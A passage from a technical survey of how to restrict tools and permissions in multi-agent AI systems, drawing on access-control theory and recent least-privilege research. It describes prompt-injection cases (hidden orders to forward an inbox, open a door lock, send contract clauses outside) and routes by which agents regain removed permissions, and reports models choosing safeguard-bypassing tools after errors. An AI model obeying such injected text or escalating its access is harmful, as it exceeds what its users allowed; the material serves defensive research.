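*A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* includes the cost of each restriction directly. For a social law η applied to a system S, it maximizes

g(η) = v(S after η) − Σᵢ c(i)·(number of actions that η takes from agent i),

where v is the value of the restricted system and c(i) is agent i's cost for each lost action. An action counts once for every state in which the law forbids it. The value is a sum over a list of formulas, each worth a stated amount if it holds.

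Suppose that preventing leaks is worth 100, being able to send the summary is worth 10, each removal subtracts 1, and every action counts once. Taking away R's access to records scores 100 − 1 = 99. Removing R's mail, C's network access and M's mail to unapproved recipients scores 110 − 3 = 107. The second law scores higher despite its extra removals because it still allows the summary to be sent.

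This kind of score is risky when an outcome must never happen. If the operator had not split M's mail into two abilities and the summary were worth 200, the highest-scoring law would allow the leak. It would be safer to require every law to prevent the outcome and use the score only to choose among the laws that do.

The paper mainly addresses the possibility that agents may know their own costs and misreport them, so it proposes an auction in which it is in each agent's interest to report truthfully. A company that runs all of its own agents could estimate the costs itself, but misreporting could arise if each department owned an agent and exaggerated how much it needed every permission. Finding the best law is NP-hard, and the paper translates the search into an integer linear program that existing solvers can handle.

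### Separation of duty

Access-control researchers have long worked on a weaker goal, which is to make sure that no small group can complete a sensitive task. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with the observation, made in 1973, that a mechanism requiring two keys can survive a single accident, deception or breach of trust. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, define a static separation-of-duty policy as

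ssod⟨{p₁, …, pₙ}, k⟩,

where the p's are the permissions that a task needs and k is between 2 and n. The policy holds if no k − 1 users together have all n permissions, so at least k users must take part.

In one example, a company needs four permissions to buy goods: placing an order, recording the invoice, confirming delivery and authorizing payment. One policy requires at least three users for the whole process, and another requires different users to place the order and authorize payment. Alice can confirm delivery and authorize payment, while Bob can place orders and record invoices. This satisfies the second policy because neither of them can both place an order and authorize payment. It violates the first because Alice and Bob have all four permissions between them, so two users can complete the process.

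Checking such a policy is coNP-complete. Li and colleagues prove this by reduction from the set-covering problem, which asks whether B of the given sets can together cover a target set. Each item to cover becomes a permission, each given set becomes a user, and k is set to B + 1. The policy fails exactly when B users together hold every permission. The check is easy when k is small. With 50 agents and k = 3, a program has only 1,225 pairs to examine.

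This goal is much weaker than preventing an outcome, as the company with R, M and C shows. Once R has lost external mail, no single agent can both read a record and mail it, so the policy for those two permissions holds with k = 2. But R and M can still leak a record together. Requiring two participants protects well when they judge requests independently, as two employees might, but much less if one orchestrator directs both agents or the same hostile document reaches both.

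Li and colleagues also describe a loophole involving time. Bob places an order, loses his ordering permission and then receives permission to authorize payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once. Similarly, R could mail out a record if it kept a copy in its memory after the operator replaced its access to records with external mail. Li and colleagues suggest either keeping a history of who did what or clearing all unfinished tasks that involve a permission before revoking it, which for R would have to include clearing its memory.

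Companies commonly enforce separation of duty through mutually exclusive roles. For example, nobody in Finance may also belong to Engineering. Checking whether each user's roles obey these rules is easy, but checking whether the rules enforce the policy is much harder. Li and colleagues show that this second check is coNP-complete even if the rules only forbid pairs of roles and the policy only forbids one user from holding all the permissions a task needs. If someone later gives a role another permission, the rules may stop enforcing the policy even though every user still obeys them. A rule that only forbids using both roles in one session is weaker still, because the user can finish the task in a second session.

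### Resiliency

Every removal also leaves fewer agents able to do some piece of legitimate work. Li, Wang and Tripunitara (2009), in *Resiliency Policies in Access Control*, study whether a task can still go ahead when people are missing, a question they took up after Hurricane Katrina. Their policy

rp⟨P, s, d, t⟩

holds if, after the removal of any s users, there are still d separate teams of at most t users each, and every team has all the permissions in P.

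In one example, five people in a business office share three permissions for releasing funds: endorsing a request, issuing the cheque and logging the transaction. If any one person is away, the other four can still form two separate teams that can each release funds. If any two are away, the remaining three can form at least one such team. But if Alice, Bob and Carl are all away, nobody can endorse a request, so the office can't release funds.

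The general problem is NP-hard, but it is simple when one team of any size is enough. The analyst counts the holders of each permission and takes the lowest count, which Li and colleagues call the tolerance bound. The remaining users can complete the task after the loss of any s users exactly when this bound is greater than s. Harder cases can also be manageable. On randomly generated examples with 100 users and six absences, pruning reduced about 1.2 billion sets of absent users to 6,653. Pruning skips a set when another set of the same size, whose users have at least as many permissions, would be a harder test.

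The tolerance bound also applies to forbidden outcomes. If agents pool their permissions freely and need all of P to cause a leak, the operator must leave some permission in P without any holder to prevent it. The tolerance bound is therefore the smallest number of agents that must lose a permission. If four agents can read records and three can send data out, at least three agents must lose a permission. If only two do, the full group can still cause the leak.

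Applying the method to the company's summary reveals a drawback that the coalition table leaves out. At the start, R can mail the summary itself if M is down. Once R and C lose their outbound channels, every summary depends on M. A second mail agent would fix this, but it would need the same restriction on recipients.

Separation of duty and resiliency are in tension, and some combinations are impossible. For example, a policy that no single user may hold every permission contradicts one that requires a single user to be able to do the whole task. Other combinations can be satisfied by assigning permissions carefully. Suppose releasing funds takes three permissions, which at least two users must be needed to cover, and the task must remain possible when any one user is absent. Li and colleagues show that three users are enough if Alice can endorse and issue, Bob can endorse and log, and Carl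 can issue and log. Any two of them can then release funds, but none can do so alone. In general, with n permissions, at least k users required and s absences tolerated, the number of users must be at least k + s and at least (s + 1)n / (n − k + 1), rounded up.

### Four kinds of removal

Removing a whole tool works whatever the model writes. The host no longer has to judge individual calls to that tool, and an auditor can confirm the change from the configuration. Removal suits tools that an agent does not need, such as C's network access if C only runs calculations. But it also blocks every legitimate use of the tool, and the agent may have a substitute. Removal can be temporary. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats the tools an agent can see as its standing authority, and argues that an agent should receive high-risk tools only when the task requires them and someone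 has authorized their use.

Narrowing a tool's arguments is usually the best choice when a legitimate task and a forbidden outcome use the same tool, as with M's mail. It requires a rule that separates the two and that software can check. A list of recipients is easy to check, but whether a paragraph reveals something about a customer is much harder to check. Narrowing is also difficult for a general tool such as a shell.

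Cutting a channel can protect against routes that nobody has listed. If R has no external mail and cannot pass anything to another agent, its data cannot leak through C, even if C has a forgotten way of sending data out. Removing only the known ways out would leave that one open. But the cut must cover every route away from R, including shared folders and relays through other agents, and it will often stop useful cooperation. A good compromise may be to replace an open channel with a narrow one, such as a program that accepts only the finished summary from R and passes it to M.

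Splitting a role means moving some of an agent's abilities to another agent. For example, a company might replace an agent that reads and pays invoices with two agents, a reader and a payer. This limits what one mistaken or compromised agent can do, and it gives the payer a chance to refuse. The group still has the same abilities, so splitting alone does not reduce what the agents can do together. It also creates a new channel, and the payer could become a confused deputy, which is an agent tricked into misusing its authority for another. Splitting is therefore most useful when combined with a restriction on what the new channel can carry or what the payer will accept.

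The choice also depends on whether every agent will obey the restriction. Research on social laws traditionally assumed that all agents obey, but van der Hoek, Roberts and Wooldridge examine what agents can achieve when only some do. If the host enforces the removals on R and C, but M's list of recipients is only an instruction in its prompt, the operator should repeat the coalition count with M's mail unrestricted. The count would then be two instead of zero, because R and M could leak a record, and so could the full group.

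## Restricting the tools and permissions of a single agent

To remove an ability from an agent, an operator needs software that refuses the action when the agent attempts it. For example, the company's mail agent, M, should write only to approved recipients. Either the program that runs the model or the mail service could enforce this. An instruction in M's prompt would not be enough, because M would still be able to send mail to other people.

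### Where software can refuse an action

Software can restrict an agent at several levels, and each one leaves something open:

| Level | What it could do for M | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | Hide the mail tool until there is a summary to send | Any use of the tool once M has it |
| Call at this step | Refuse to send mail until a person has approved the summary | A wrong recipient or different text |
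| Arguments | Refuse any recipient who is not on the list | Harmful text to a listed recipient |
| Returned data | Strip customers' details from mailbox searches | Details that reach M another way |
| Operating system and network | Block every connection except to the mail server | Anything the mail server will send |

If an operator hides a tool, the host must also refuse calls to it, because a model can call a tool it was not offered. In an experiment by Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026), the small model Llama-3.1-8B called nonexistent tools in 96 of 544 scenarios. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes where a check can go in Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents. Pi notifies extensions before it runs each tool call, and an extension can cancel the call and tell the model why.

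Limits on the data returned to an agent matter because the records agent, R, can lose access to the customer database and still have the records it has already read.

Operating-system restrictions matter most for the code agent, C. Checking a shell command before it runs requires predicting what it will do, while the operating system handles each attempt the command makes to open a file or connection. Tool servers need their own limits, because restricting the agent's process may not restrict them. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers often run with broad access to the host machine.

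The agent should also never hold the real password or access token, because either could let it bypass the check. The MiniScope system (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent only a session token. A separate program checks each call and attaches the user's real credentials if the call is allowed.

### What an instruction in the prompt achieves

A good test of an instruction is whether agents avoid powerful tools they do not need. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) built 544 scenarios, each with one task and six tools that could all complete it. Three of the tools had broader access than the task needed, affected more than it required, or bypassed safeguards. In one scenario, a user wants to change an employee's manager. One tool updates the field through the usual personnel system, while another skips the checks and writes directly to the employee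 database. Each of the three ordinary tools returned a temporary error on the first call and worked on the second.

Six of the 11 models used a more powerful tool in over 30% of scenarios before they had tried every ordinary one. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B.

These rates mostly reflect how agents react to errors. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 more after trying two. When Parkinson and colleagues reran the scenarios on Qwen3-8B, its rate was 56.6% with the errors and 8.1% without them. Real services do sometimes fail, so the problem is realistic, but the 30% figure is not an estimate of the rate under ordinary conditions.

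Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its use of overly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues applied one such method to two small models. On Qwen2.5-7B, a score for harmful behavior fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the use of overly powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. On the other model, the use of these tools fell slightly. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, but Qwen3-8B still chose an overly powerful tool in 27% of scenarios.

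Parkinson and colleagues also tested an instruction to use the minimum permissions, avoid elevated tools, and retry at the same level after a failure. In another condition, they added a label to each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The table shows how often five of their eight models used a more powerful tool at any point:

| Model | Neither | Instruction | Instruction and labels |
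|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The instruction mainly delayed Qwen3-8B's use of powerful tools. The model used one before trying all the ordinary tools in 29.8% of scenarios, down from 56.6%, but it more often used one after trying them all. Labels without the instruction had a similar effect on several models.

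Removing the three powerful tools would have brought every figure in the table to zero, and agents could still have completed every task with an ordinary tool. The instruction is worth adding when an agent has to keep powerful tools, and it also helped some models finish their work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported failure, so it completed 19.9% of tasks without the instruction and 32.0% with it. Newer models may follow such instructions more closely, but they would still have the tools.

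### Settings in current agent products

Many online services grant access through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize a program to act on their account with another service. The service issues a token with one or more scopes, such as permission to read mail. These are often bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. MCP also uses OAuth for connections over the web. The MCP specification recommends starting with minimal scopes and requesting more when needed, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026).

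Products differ in when they ask the user. In late 2025, Zhu and colleagues found four patterns:

- **Every call:** Claude showed the user each call to a custom MCP server, with its arguments, and waited for approval.
- **Risky calls only:** OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran low-risk operations automatically and asked about others, such as network access.
- **Once, at setup:** ChatGPT and Claude asked for a fixed set of permissions when a user connected a service such as Gmail.
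- **Never:** People who built agents with their own tools had to configure the permissions themselves, and often granted too much.

The permissions approved at setup can allow an agent to do far more than the product offers. Zhu and colleagues compared the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for connections to services such as Gmail and Google Drive with the smallest set needed for the advertised actions. Six of the connections requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection offered only reading, but it requested access to 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail. An optional permission in Claude's Google Drive connection similarly allowed it to change and delete files.

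When prompts are frequent, a reviewer who nearly always agrees could easily approve a bad request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, though most of those requests may have been reasonable. Fixed rules avoid this problem for actions that should never happen. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in 2025, users could list tools and commands to allow, ask about or deny, and a deny rule took precedence over the others.

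Short-lived credentials limit how long a mistake can last. A GitHub App, for example, can issue tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends credentials that expire automatically and limits that tighten when an agent handles sensitive data. An agent that makes only proper calls may still hold a permission long after its task has ended, which expiry addresses and a check on each call does not. *CreepScope* (2026) treats whether calls are proper and whether permissions outlast the task as separate properties.

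A restriction on one agent also depends on what its sub-agents receive, and the defaults differ:

| System | What a sub-agent has by default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (2025 documentation) | All of the main agent's tools, unless its definition lists particular ones |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (2025 documentation) | The tools in its own definition, not those of the agent that called it |
| MCP | Everything the token's scopes allow, if it shares the main agent's connection |

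In Claude Code, a sub-agent without its own tool list is no safer than the agent that started it. With OpenAI's kit, a developer can remove a tool from the main agent but leave it with a specialist that the main agent can call, leaving the main agent indirect access to it. Sub-agents left a similar gap in OpenCode's Plan mode. *Authority Is Not a String* proposes a stricter arrangement called CapScope, in which the host limits the permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any files or tool output. Sub-agents can receive only permissions within that limit.

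### Working out what a task needs

Several research systems try to give an agent only the tools and permissions its current task requires. They differ in the level at which they restrict the agent and in who or what writes the rules.

Risk-aware causal gating, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, controls which tools the model can see. Someone first describes what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is, and which facts must be established before the agent may use it. A program then searches for the cheapest sequence of tools that reaches the goal. Each sequence has the score

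total tool cost + λ × total risk,

where a low-risk tool has risk 0, a medium-risk tool 1 and a high-risk tool 4, and λ sets how much risk counts. The model sees only the next step of the best sequence. If that step is risky, the tool stays hidden until the required facts are in place. An agent asked to summarize an email never sees the tool for sending one. If the user asks for a reply, that tool appears only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

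The researchers tested the method on 80 tasks designed to make risky tools tempting, with hostile instructions hidden in the text the agent read. They simulated an agent that obeyed every hidden instruction it could. When this agent was shown every tool, it made the harmful call in all trials. Choosing tools by usefulness alone reduced this to 25% of trials, and gating reduced it to zero.

Seven real models gave the same results, 25% and zero. But the test forced them to pick a visible tool wherever the hosting service supported this, so it shows very little about whether they would have refused.

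Gating blocked more legitimate work when λ was lower. At the default of 2, it blocked none of the tasks that needed a risky tool, but at 0.5 it blocked half of them. A low λ gives risk less weight, so the search takes a short route through a risky tool, which the gate then blocks because nobody has authorized it. With a higher λ, the search takes a longer route that obtains the authorization first.

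The required facts also have to mean what their names suggest. In the benchmark, reading an email is enough to set "deletion approved", which most users would not consider approval. If hostile text can set such a fact, the protection fails completely. AgenTRIM likewise limits the tools that an agent sees at each step.

MiniScope limits an agent's permissions by choosing its OAuth scopes. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the set of scopes that covers every call in it with the lowest total weight, where a scope's weight is the number of operations it allows. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a higher total, because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be authorized through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

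The user then approves any new scope once, for the session or permanently. Suppose an agent replying to an email finds a hidden instruction to delete the message. Its new plan needs full access to the mailbox, so the user has to approve that scope and has a chance to notice the change. MiniScope cannot stop a hidden instruction that stays within an approved scope, such as one that changes the recipient of a permitted email. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* also criticizes Zhu and colleagues for not discussing whether the optimal set is unique. If two sets tie, the solver chooses between them arbitrarily.

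Asking a language model to choose the scopes worked less well. On synthetic requests for ten real applications, the scopes that models chose allowed 3% to 119% more operations on average than MiniScope's. The models did well when each operation belonged to a single scope, but made many mistakes when scopes overlapped.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of each tool call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the agent gets more information. In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The list requires reading recent mail and posting a summary on the messaging service Slack, so the model proposes allowing both. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that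 name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox, but Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email.

A separate logic solver, which the hostile text cannot influence, compares each new set of rules with the old one. An update takes effect automatically only if every call it allows was already allowed. Any other update needs approval, including one that removes one permission and adds another.

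Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden hostile instructions, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. Both tests imitated a careless user by automatically approving every expansion of the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. A simpler defense that removed whole tools before the agent started stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to either block a tool completely or allow it to be used with any arguments.

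In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have the services that receive an agent's calls decide whether to allow them. A bank using OAuth can only check whether an agent may make transfers, even if the user's request was to send Bob $100. In their system, PAuth, each service receives the user's request and uses a language model to translate it once into the exact call to expect. If a user wants to pay a quarter of a Citibank balance from a Chase account, Chase expects a transfer to Citibank of the balance divided by four. Citibank signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot alter the figure. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and asks the user about one of $101.

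PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks in its benchmark and blocked all 634 harmful calls. This is an impressive result for tasks that fully determine which calls the agent should make. PAuth would be harder to apply to Alice's to-do list, where nobody can know the right calls until the agent has read the email. Every service has to adopt the system and run a language model, and users have to review each request carefully before they send it.

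Elastic least privilege, which Parkinson and two colleagues propose in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, limits how much authority an agent holds and for how long. The agent starts with a small baseline and can borrow more within limits that its owner has set. Borrowing draws on a budget at a rate of

s × the sum of h × w over everything borrowed.

Here w is the power of each permission (1 for reading, 3 for writing, 9 for administration), and h starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out. In this example, s is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three and 3 when it has two. The system denies any request for the third.

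An agent that reads public comments on a software project already has untrusted input. If it needs to fix a fault in the code, read access would use 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Read and write access together would use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The multiplier rises from 1.5 to 3 because writing to a public project is also a way to send data out. The agent therefore uses far fewer units if it diagnoses the fault before asking for write access.

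The rule against combining certain permissions applies to every permission an agent has held during a session, including those it has returned. If agent R had read both customer records and text from outsiders, it could not then borrow permission to use external mail. The rule may also block legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project.

So far the proposal has been tested only in a simulation with illustrative numbers. Its guarantees hold however the agent behaves, but the expected savings depend on agents responding to the costs they see. The later experiment with labels gives only modest support for this, since labels alone often delayed the use of powerful tools without preventing it. But that experiment did not charge the agents anything, and an enforced budget might work better.

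The systems also differ in who sets the limits and what they cost in legitimate work:

| System | Who or what sets the limits | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-aware causal gating | People who describe and label the tools | None blocked at the default setting |
| MiniScope | A solver, with the user's approval | 1–6% more time; confirmations for 18–60% of simulated requests |
| Progent | A language model, within any fixed rules | Similar task success; 6% of rule updates on AgentDojo needed approval |
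| PAuth | Each service's language model | None of 100 tasks blocked |
| Elastic least privilege | The agent's owner and the security team | Not yet measured |

These figures are not directly comparable because each system was tested on different tasks. The evaluations of MiniScope and gating also used artificial requests, which are probably tidier than real users' requests.

### Fixed permissions or permissions for each task

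An operator can set an agent's permissions once, at deployment, or narrow them for each task. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, argues against fixed permissions because they have to include every tool the role might ever need. The agent then holds the credentials for all of those tools during every task, and withholding the ones a task doesn't need would prevent anyone from misusing them.

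*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) gives some direct evidence for narrowing an agent's permissions. In a controlled experiment, agents that had seen hostile text made requests outside their tasks. With broad credentials, 1,649 of the sampled requests went through, while none did under any of three narrower arrangements. However, agents completed few legitimate tasks in a separate test on AgentDojo, so the practical benefit is less clear.

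Fixed permissions are much easier to audit, and they give an attacker no decision to influence while the agent is running. Narrowing permissions for each task adds a step that can go wrong, whether a language model writes the rules or a tired user approves them. It also makes what a group of agents can reach harder to calculate, because the answer changes with every task. The operator should base that calculation on the broadest permissions each agent could ever receive, including any that a user might approve.

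It makes sense to combine a fixed outer limit with narrower permissions for each task. Progent supports this through fixed rules that no task can override, and elastic least privilege through limits its owner sets. Shi and colleagues found that updating the rules during a task gave better security and more completed work than keeping the initial rules, even when every expansion of permissions was approved automatically.

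The narrower layer is most useful for a general assistant, whose next task is unpredictable. M sends the same kind of summary to the same people every month, so a fixed list of recipients is enough. Having a language model rewrite that list each month would only add chances for mistakes.

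## Keeping a restriction in force when agents delegate or share resources

A filter on one agent's tool calls doesn't block calls that other agents make for it, and it can stop applying if someone changes the agent's settings. An operator who has removed a permission therefore needs to know whether the agent could get it back, and how to delegate tasks without granting more permissions than intended.

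### How a removed permission comes back

Suppose the operator has removed the records agent R's access to external mail. The mail agent, M, might still send a message on R's behalf or give R the password M uses for the mail server. An agent that can edit R's configuration might also restore the mail tool. Only this last action changes R's recorded permissions, so an audit of those permissions would miss the other two.

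*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates the first route on AIOS-AutoGen, a framework in which agents broadcast messages to one another. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source on a system that already has a door-lock agent. The search agent has no access to the lock, but hidden instructions in its prompt make it ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search, and the lock agent does so. Hostile text in a search result could make a harmless search agent do the same.

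An agent can also keep a permission after it has been withdrawn. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a worker agent that resumes after the user has cancelled the task and still has a valid token. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri, 2026) examined LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and the authorization model of the Model Context Protocol, and found that three had no built-in way to confine a delegated agent and the fourth had only a partial one. Dantuluri's company, VotalAI, has a product in this area.

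### Whether an agent can ever regain a right

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, put the question in a general form. Their model is a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, say, or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. The table changes only through a fixed set of commands. A command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, enters or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For the company, one command might be:

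*If M may configure R, and M may send through the mail server, enter "send" in R's cell for the mail server.*

The safety question is whether some sequence of commands could add a given right to a cell of the table that lacked it. The analyst first deletes any "reliable" subjects from the table, because a trusted administrator can grant almost any right and the answer would otherwise nearly always be yes. A language-model agent that can be manipulated should stay in the table.

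Harrison and colleagues proved that no program can answer this question for every system. Their proof builds an access matrix that imitates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and its symbol becomes a right the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state, and ownership links each square to the next. The commands copy the machine's moves, creating a new subject whenever it needs more tape. The right representing the final state leaks only if the machine reaches that state, and no program can predict this for every machine.

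Despite this result, it is still possible to prove that a particular system is safe. If no command can create anything, the question is decidable, but it is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponential time. An operator can get a cautious answer faster by ignoring deletions. Commands only check that rights are present, so keeping extra rights never blocks a command. The simplified system therefore includes every right that an agent could really acquire. This is the same closure calculation as before, and it is quick if each command involves only a few agents and resources.

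This shortcut fails when agents can create sub-agents without limit. Bishop notes in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that the general question remains undecidable even if nothing is ever deleted. A cap on the number of sub-agents would help, because the analyst could then list them all in advance.

The 1976 definition also differs slightly from what an operator needs to know. It counts a right as leaked whenever a command enters it into a cell that lacked it just before, even if the cell contained it at the start. The operator wants to know whether an agent that now lacks a specific right to a specific resource can acquire it, for example whether R can gain the right to use the mail server. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions of the question, correct two errors in the original paper, and prove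 that the operator's version is also undecidable in general.

### The take-grant model

Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to this result, as Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains. It replaces the arbitrary commands with four fixed rules:

- **Take:** An agent with the "take" right over another agent or object can copy any right that the other one has.
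- **Grant:** An agent with the "grant" right over another agent or object can give it any right that the first agent has.
- **Create:** An agent can create a new agent or object and have any rights over it.
- **Remove:** An agent can give up its own rights over something.

With these rules, a program can test whether an agent could ever acquire a right, and the test takes time proportional to the size of the system, even though agents can create any number of new objects.

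The test finds routes that are easy to miss by eye. Suppose R can grant rights to M, but M has no take or grant right over R. It looks as if rights can only flow from R to M. If the two cooperate, though, R can acquire M's mail right in four steps:

1. R creates a folder, with take and grant rights over it.
2. R gives M the right to grant things to the folder.
3. M grants its mail right to the folder.
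4. R takes the mail right from the folder.

The folder works like a shared password store. In general, if take or grant rights link a group of agents, in either direction, every agent in the group can get any right that one of them has.

Snyder also worked out when an agent can steal a right, meaning acquire it without any original holder granting it. The thief must be able to get the take right over a holder. The holder may still help by granting something else, since it could be tricked into doing so. Snyder then showed how to calculate the smallest number of agents that must act for a right to move, and called this the conspiracy. For a company, this roughly measures how many agents an attacker would have to mislead.

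Agents can pass information to each other without transferring any rights. Bishop gives separate rules for this, covering routes such as the drafts folder that R can write to and M can read. Proving that R will never regain external mail therefore does not prove that records stay inside the company.

### Delegation that can only narrow

In the take-grant model, an agent can pass on everything it has. Several designs for AI agents limit this by giving a sub-agent only those permissions that appear in both the delegating agent's grant and the sub-agent's own role. Suppose the company adds an orchestrator to run the monthly summary, and R uses a small formatting agent:

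| Step | Delegating agent's or user's grant | Receiving agent's role allows | Receiving agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. User to orchestrator | Read records, write drafts, send mail, read calendar | Read records, write drafts, send mail | Read records, write drafts, send mail |
| 2. Orchestrator to R | Read records, write drafts, send mail | Read records, write drafts, run reports | Read records, write drafts |
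| 3. R to formatter | Read records, write drafts | Write drafts, send mail | Write drafts |

The formatter cannot send mail in this task, although its role allows it, because R had no mail permission to pass on. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that no chain of this kind can permit an effect outside the user's original grant. The proof is a simple induction, since each step can only remove permissions. Its assumptions are harder to meet, because the credential has to carry the real limits, not just a scope such as "may send mail", and software that can interpret those limits has to check every action.

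Tran-Truong and colleagues narrow more than the list of tools. In their system, each grant names a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may carry, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may use, and how many more times it may delegate. A new grant may not exceed its parent on any of these, and it must allow fewer further delegations. In their example, an orchestrator that summarizes a confidential contract can send results to the user or to an internal destination, and it delegates the formatting to a worker that can send only to the user. If hidden text in the contract tells the worker to send clauses to an outside address, the software blocks the message. It would also block any new grant that included that address.

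Naming the holder in a grant also stops other agents from using it if it is passed on, because the software rejects a grant presented by anyone else. Revoking a grant also revokes every grant derived from it, so a worker that resumes late can't use a derived grant that has been revoked. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar check on signed delegations, which verifies the signature, the narrowing of permissions and any revocation at every step, without relying on an earlier finding that the chain was valid.

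Tran-Truong and colleagues exposed two open models to hostile instructions in 45 test cases. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44, but the software blocked all of these actions. In a separate study of 90 longer conversations, the leakage rate fell from 84.4% to 20%, and agents completed every task.

Narrowing requires a way to tell whether one permission is smaller than another. This is easy for lists of tools but harder for permissions like "edit customer notes" and "edit anything from last month". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) concludes that each domain needs its own ordering of permissions. Surapani and colleagues caution that narrowing at every step is still a design intuition shared by a few early sources, though the alternative, letting each sub-agent inherit everything, has few advantages.

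### What narrowing leaves open

Suppose the orchestrator also delegates to M, giving it permission only to send mail. Both grants are properly narrowed, but R and M together can still leak a record. The theorem still holds, because the user's grant included both reading records and sending mail, and the theorem doesn't rule out combining them.

Limits on quantity have a similar gap. Wei and Xiong point out that two agents that are each allowed to make one purchase can buy two items, even if the user wanted only one. They propose a shared ledger in which an agent must reserve part of the budget before it acts, and no two agents can reserve the same part.

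Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that if outsiders can observe an authorized destination, software cannot prevent leaks to it without checking the content or quantity of what agents send. An outside auditor on M's list of recipients would be such a destination.

### Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, tries to close the first of these gaps by combining narrowing with a record of what the agents have already done. The system, called the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway allows an action only if it meets six conditions:

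1. **Identity:** The gateway can verify which agent in the chain is acting.
2. **Scope:** The action is within the agent's narrowed permissions, does not complete a forbidden combination with earlier actions in the session, and stays within budgets for things such as irreversible effects and the depth of delegation.
3. **Context:** The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can replay an old one.
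4. **Approval:** If a weighted score for irreversibility, reach and sensitivity is above a threshold, the agent has a single-use approval for exactly this action.
5. **Evidence:** The gateway can record the action in a tamper-evident log.
6. **Intent:** The action fits the resources and types of action that the user declared at the start.

The combination rules in the second condition are the most distinctive part. A rule might forbid both reading confidential data and sending anything outside in the same session. Once R has read a record, M can no longer send external mail, no matter how the record might have reached M. Longer rules forbid a sequence, such as reading data, then writing a file, then sending an internal message.

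To write these rules, an operator assigns each tool to one type of action, lists the forbidden outcomes, and finds the shortest sequence of actions that leads to each outcome. The operator then turns these sequences into rules and calculates what share of the listed outcomes they cover. Each of the six domains in the evaluation needed three to nine pairs of actions, plus up to eight longer sequences. The work is modest and depends more on the number of forbidden outcomes than on the number of tools.

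Muruaga proves that agents cannot produce a forbidden outcome if the rules are complete and the gateway checks one action at a time. The proof assumes that each forbidden outcome requires at least one particular pair of action types. If a record can leave by mail or through the code agent's network connection, and the operator has classed these as different types, each route needs its own rule. A missing rule can hide a real danger, as can a missing entry in a list of minimal unsafe sets. A shell can also break the proof's assumption, because it can read a file and send it out in a single command, which the gateway would count as one action of one type.

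The rule would also stop the monthly summary. The user can permit a forbidden pair by declaring an intent that authorizes both types of action. The leak then becomes possible again unless another control, such as a list of approved recipients for M, stops it.

#### Results on attacks

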